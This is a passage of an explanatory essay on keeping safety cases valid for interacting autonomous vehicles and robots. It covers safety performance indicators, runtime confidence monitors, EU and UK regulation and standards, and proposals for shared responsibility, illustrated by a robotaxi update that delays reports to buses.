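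Before an update takes effect, companies can gather some evidence by running the new version in shadow mode, in which it processes real pictures but does not control the car. Herd and colleagues suggest adding the results to their separate tallies for each kind of weather and light. Shadow mode can test whether the new version finds pedestrians, but not how a bus will react to a late report, because the new version sends no reports in this mode.

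*R-BED* (2026) recommends that, in the meantime, every conclusion of an evaluation should come with an expiry date, a list of conditions that invalidate it and a way to detect those conditions. Engineers then don't have to rerun every test continuously. The bus company could write "valid until the robotaxi software changes" beside its 300 reports, but it would still need a way to find out when the software changes.

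### Indicators that a claim is failing

A dynamic assurance case is one that engineers or software keep updating with data from operation. Its main tool is the safety performance indicator, which aviation has long used and which UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, now requires. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers attach a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

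The bus company could measure the share of robotaxi reports that arrive more than 0.3 seconds late and set a threshold of one in a thousand. On Wednesday morning, the share would exceed that threshold within the first few thousand reports, even if nobody had announced the update. This measure is a leading indicator because it can give a warning before anyone is hurt. A count of collisions is a lagging indicator, and lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

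A claim can be false even while its indicator stays within the threshold. If the update makes the robotaxis miss children only in fog, the reports will be wrong but still arrive on time, which will satisfy the timing indicator. Ratiu and colleagues add that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. They propose further monitors for the indicators, such as one that records every loss that no low-level indicator predicted. This is sensible, but such a monitor can reveal the first gap only after a loss has occurred.

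Herd and Heinemann (2026), researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, built a working example in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They simulated a car that uses a neural network to detect traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests, the network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%), which was the initial evidence for the claim that it performs well enough. During the simulated drives, a monitor counted a picture as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones.

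The monitor works through the pictures in groups of ten. With *r* good pictures and *s* violations, it calculates

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

A group of ten good pictures gives 83% belief and 17% uncertainty. A group with seven good pictures and three violations gives 58% belief, 25% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. The software then combines this result with the existing confidence in the claim, which rises gradually after good groups but drops at once after violations. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule over the usual Bayesian calculation because they wanted a prompt reaction, so the result is a warning level rather than a probability that the claim is true.

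Confidence behaved as intended. It fell when the network missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then recovered slowly. It rose on a stretch without violations. After a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because there was too little data.

The published threshold is too lenient for the claim, however. A network that missed four cones out of ten in every picture would never cause a violation, so confidence in its performance would keep rising while it found only 60% of the cones instead of 95.7%. The monitor also got the true position of every cone from the simulator, and a car on a real road would need another way to detect missed cones. Finally, the calculation treats successive groups of pictures as independent, although they may show the same cones.

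An indicator also doesn't measure how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect indicators to the level of risk for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. They address practical drift, in which operators relax one precaution after another because nothing bad happens. In their illustrative figures, a backup that takes over from the camera software works in 24 of 32 tests. In service, operators let the camera software keep control for longer to save time on the runway, and the backup then fails in four of ten operations, two more than the indicator allowed.

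Updating the risk calculation with these failures raises the probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations, an increase of 49%. The official risk category is still "low" because each category covers a wide range, so someone monitoring only the category would notice the change late. If operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 15 times its original value, possibly without any aircraft having left the runway, in which case someone monitoring only accidents would miss the increase.

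Somebody then has to act, and the responses that Ratiu and colleagues list range from lower speeds, through a smaller operating area, to grounding the fleet. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building and maintaining assurance cases, lets the software that evaluates the case report whether the case is valid but never take control of the system. The system's own safety functions or its operator must determine the response. This arrangement is clear for one fleet, but in the example the bus company's indicator crosses its threshold and the software that needs changing belongs to the robotaxi company.

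### What the law and the standards require

European law mostly addresses the maker of a product. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. The regulation covers products such as farm and factory robots, while road vehicles have their own approval rules. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* points out that the old directive already counts "assemblies of machinery" as machinery. A fleet of warehouse robots with one manufacturer can therefore be one product, but this doesn't help with the traffic on a street, which has no single manufacturer.

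The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. EUROGIP notes that a vision system that detects people near a machine could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment also changes the Machinery Regulation so that the two laws fit together. Before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) read the proposal as shifting industrial AI towards each sector's product-safety rules.

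In 2022, the EU adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) summarises them as a fixed set of test scenarios, a review of the safety concept, a check on whether simulations are credible, and reports from service. According to the paper, the rules also set a target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours, which is closer to a demonstrated level of risk than anything in the machinery rules. But by the 3/λ rule, supporting that target from operation alone takes 30 million hours without a hazardous event, or about eight years for a thousand vehicles that each run ten hours a day.

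Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the safety principles must seek to make British roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. This aim is unusually broad because it concerns risk across the whole road system, but the Act does not specify how to measure the reduction. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* proposes reports that would compare automated vehicles with conventional driving and with their own earlier record. American crash reports can't support such a comparison because they don't include mileage. California's order to leave an emergency area within two minutes addresses an interaction between systems with different owners, but it prescribes a behaviour and sets no limit on ambulance delays.

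The technical standards are more detailed and mostly narrower:

| Standard | What it covers | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | One autonomous product | A sound safety case, with indicators |
| ISO 21448 | One road vehicle | A search for situations that a correctly working function handles badly |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in one road vehicle | Evidence for an assurance argument |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 (Germany) | One autonomous system, though it refers to DDIs, which several makers could exchange | An assurance case for safety and other kinds of trustworthiness |
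| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety functions that use AI | No requirements, only guidance on methods |

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) confirms that UL 4600 and safety cases are used to argue that a single system is acceptable. UL 4600 requires makers to address the risks of software updates and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. The robotaxi company would therefore have to re-examine its own safety case on Tuesday night, but not the bus company's. Aviation has a similar gap. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025) focuses on single vehicles and omits issues specific to swarms.

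None of these standards requires a manufacturer to measure how much harm its safety mechanism prevents. Burton and McDermid criticise ISO 21448 for giving no guidance on how to set numerical limits for acceptable risk. Conventional functional safety standards contain failure probabilities, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* explains that these apply to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe development methods without stating how effective the methods must be. UL 4600 comes closest to requiring a measurement. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it "highly recommends" that manufacturers estimate the risk that remains after their safety measures and compare the estimate with what happens in service. But it doesn't require them to estimate the risk without those measures, which they would also need to show a reduction.

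One reason for this reliance on methods is that a regulator can check within weeks whether a company has done a hazard analysis, while measuring a reduction in risk can take years and require the product to be on the road first. But following a process is weak evidence of a particular reduction, especially when the process covers only the product itself. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that system failures in which the parts work correctly often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly.

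### One responsible operator

The simplest proposal is to make one party answer for the combination, as a baler leads its tractor during a job. A port operator could do this because it decides which robots may enter. It can demand notice of every update, turn away any robot whose owner refuses, and keep one safety case for the whole site.

ExamAI, the German project on testing and auditing AI behind *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, divides the top claims similarly. A supplier answers for its component, a manufacturer for the intended use of the whole system, and an operating company for how it actually uses the system.

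The objection is that nobody in a city has the kind of control that the port operator has over the gate. If a law made the bus company answer for the robotaxis as well, the company would be liable for them without being able to inspect or stop them, and it might reasonably take its buses off the road. If it had the power to stop its competitors' vehicles, it could use that power for commercial gain.

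### Assurance cases as the basis for audits

ExamAI proposes that auditors judge an assurance case instead of checking whether prescribed methods were used. The supplier, manufacturer and operator would contribute to a single case that covers the component through to its actual use, with indicators attached to its claims. This suits AI better because nobody yet knows which methods are good enough to prescribe. The bus company's case could also state the robotaxi company's timing as an assumption, and an auditor would ask who guarantees that timing.

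At a workshop, experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies raised several objections to the proposal. As with modular cases, auditors may disagree about the same argument, and companies want to keep their trade secrets. People who understand both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare, and a checklist can be quicker and cheaper.

The project recommended trial areas, support for writing standards, and closer collaboration between AI and safety researchers. These could reduce disagreement between auditors over time, but they would not give an auditor of the bus company the right to see the robotaxi company's files.

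### Minimum safety functions in the network

*Death by AI* (Falco, 2020) proposes putting some safety functions into the communication network, the one thing that all the machines in a city share. The network would be separate from the Internet. It would alert machines to current delays and to nearby machines in distress, ensure that important messages reach everybody, and detect conflicting commands, such as two cars being sent to the same parking space. Machines could also vote to expel one that endangers the others. The network would warn the expelled machine and let it finish its last command if that is safe.

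The function that reports delays would help when the network is congested. In Falco's example, a car allows two seconds for a warning from a dog's collar, but the network currently takes three, so the car slows down. The function would not help with Tuesday's update unless the network also measured delays inside the robotaxis, because the extra 0.4-second delay occurs before the report is sent.

The classic objection is the end-to-end argument, made by the Internet's designers, that functions usually belong in the applications at the edges of the network. A function in the network burdens every application, including those that don't need it, and the network has less information than the application about what a message means. Falco replies that safety justifies an exception, but acknowledges that the costs, benefits and technical feasibility still need study.

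Voting can also expel a machine that is right. Suppose nine robotaxis with the same camera software report a clear road in fog, while one bus with radar reports a child. The majority could expel the bus even though its report is correct. Expulsion also removes a machine only from the network, so a stalled robotaxi would still block the fire engine. The San Francisco power cut disabled mobile networks when the cars needed help, so a safety network would need its own emergency power.

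### A public authority for the shared streets

A public authority could have the power that the other proposals lack. The grid operator already has it when the "traffic light" is red. For vehicles, the closest detailed proposal comes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. As Burton and McDermid describe it, a company submits a safety case before its vehicles go into service, and a separate in-use regulator then analyses data from the road. The regulator works with a manufacturer if that company alone has too many accidents, and changes the technical rules if all manufacturers do.

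The power cut would fit neither case. The robotaxis and the ambulances each had an owner, and the harm came from how they interacted. A regulator that compares manufacturers' accident rates wouldn't count a late ambulance. It would also act mainly after harm had occurred, and Burton and McDermid say that early indicators for regulators still need research. They leave open how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, operators and authorities. If the authority also runs the traffic signals, it has to judge its own part in an accident.

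These objections concern what the authority measures and whom it supervises, so a city or state could meet some of them through its licence conditions. It could require companies to publish what other owners may rely on, such as how soon their cars report a pedestrian, and to give a week's notice of any update that changes it. The bus company would then have known about the 0.4 seconds before Tuesday. An urgent repair couldn't wait a week, so the car company would need to be able to install it at once and tell the others the same night. The buses would then drive more slowly until the bus company's engineers had checked the case.
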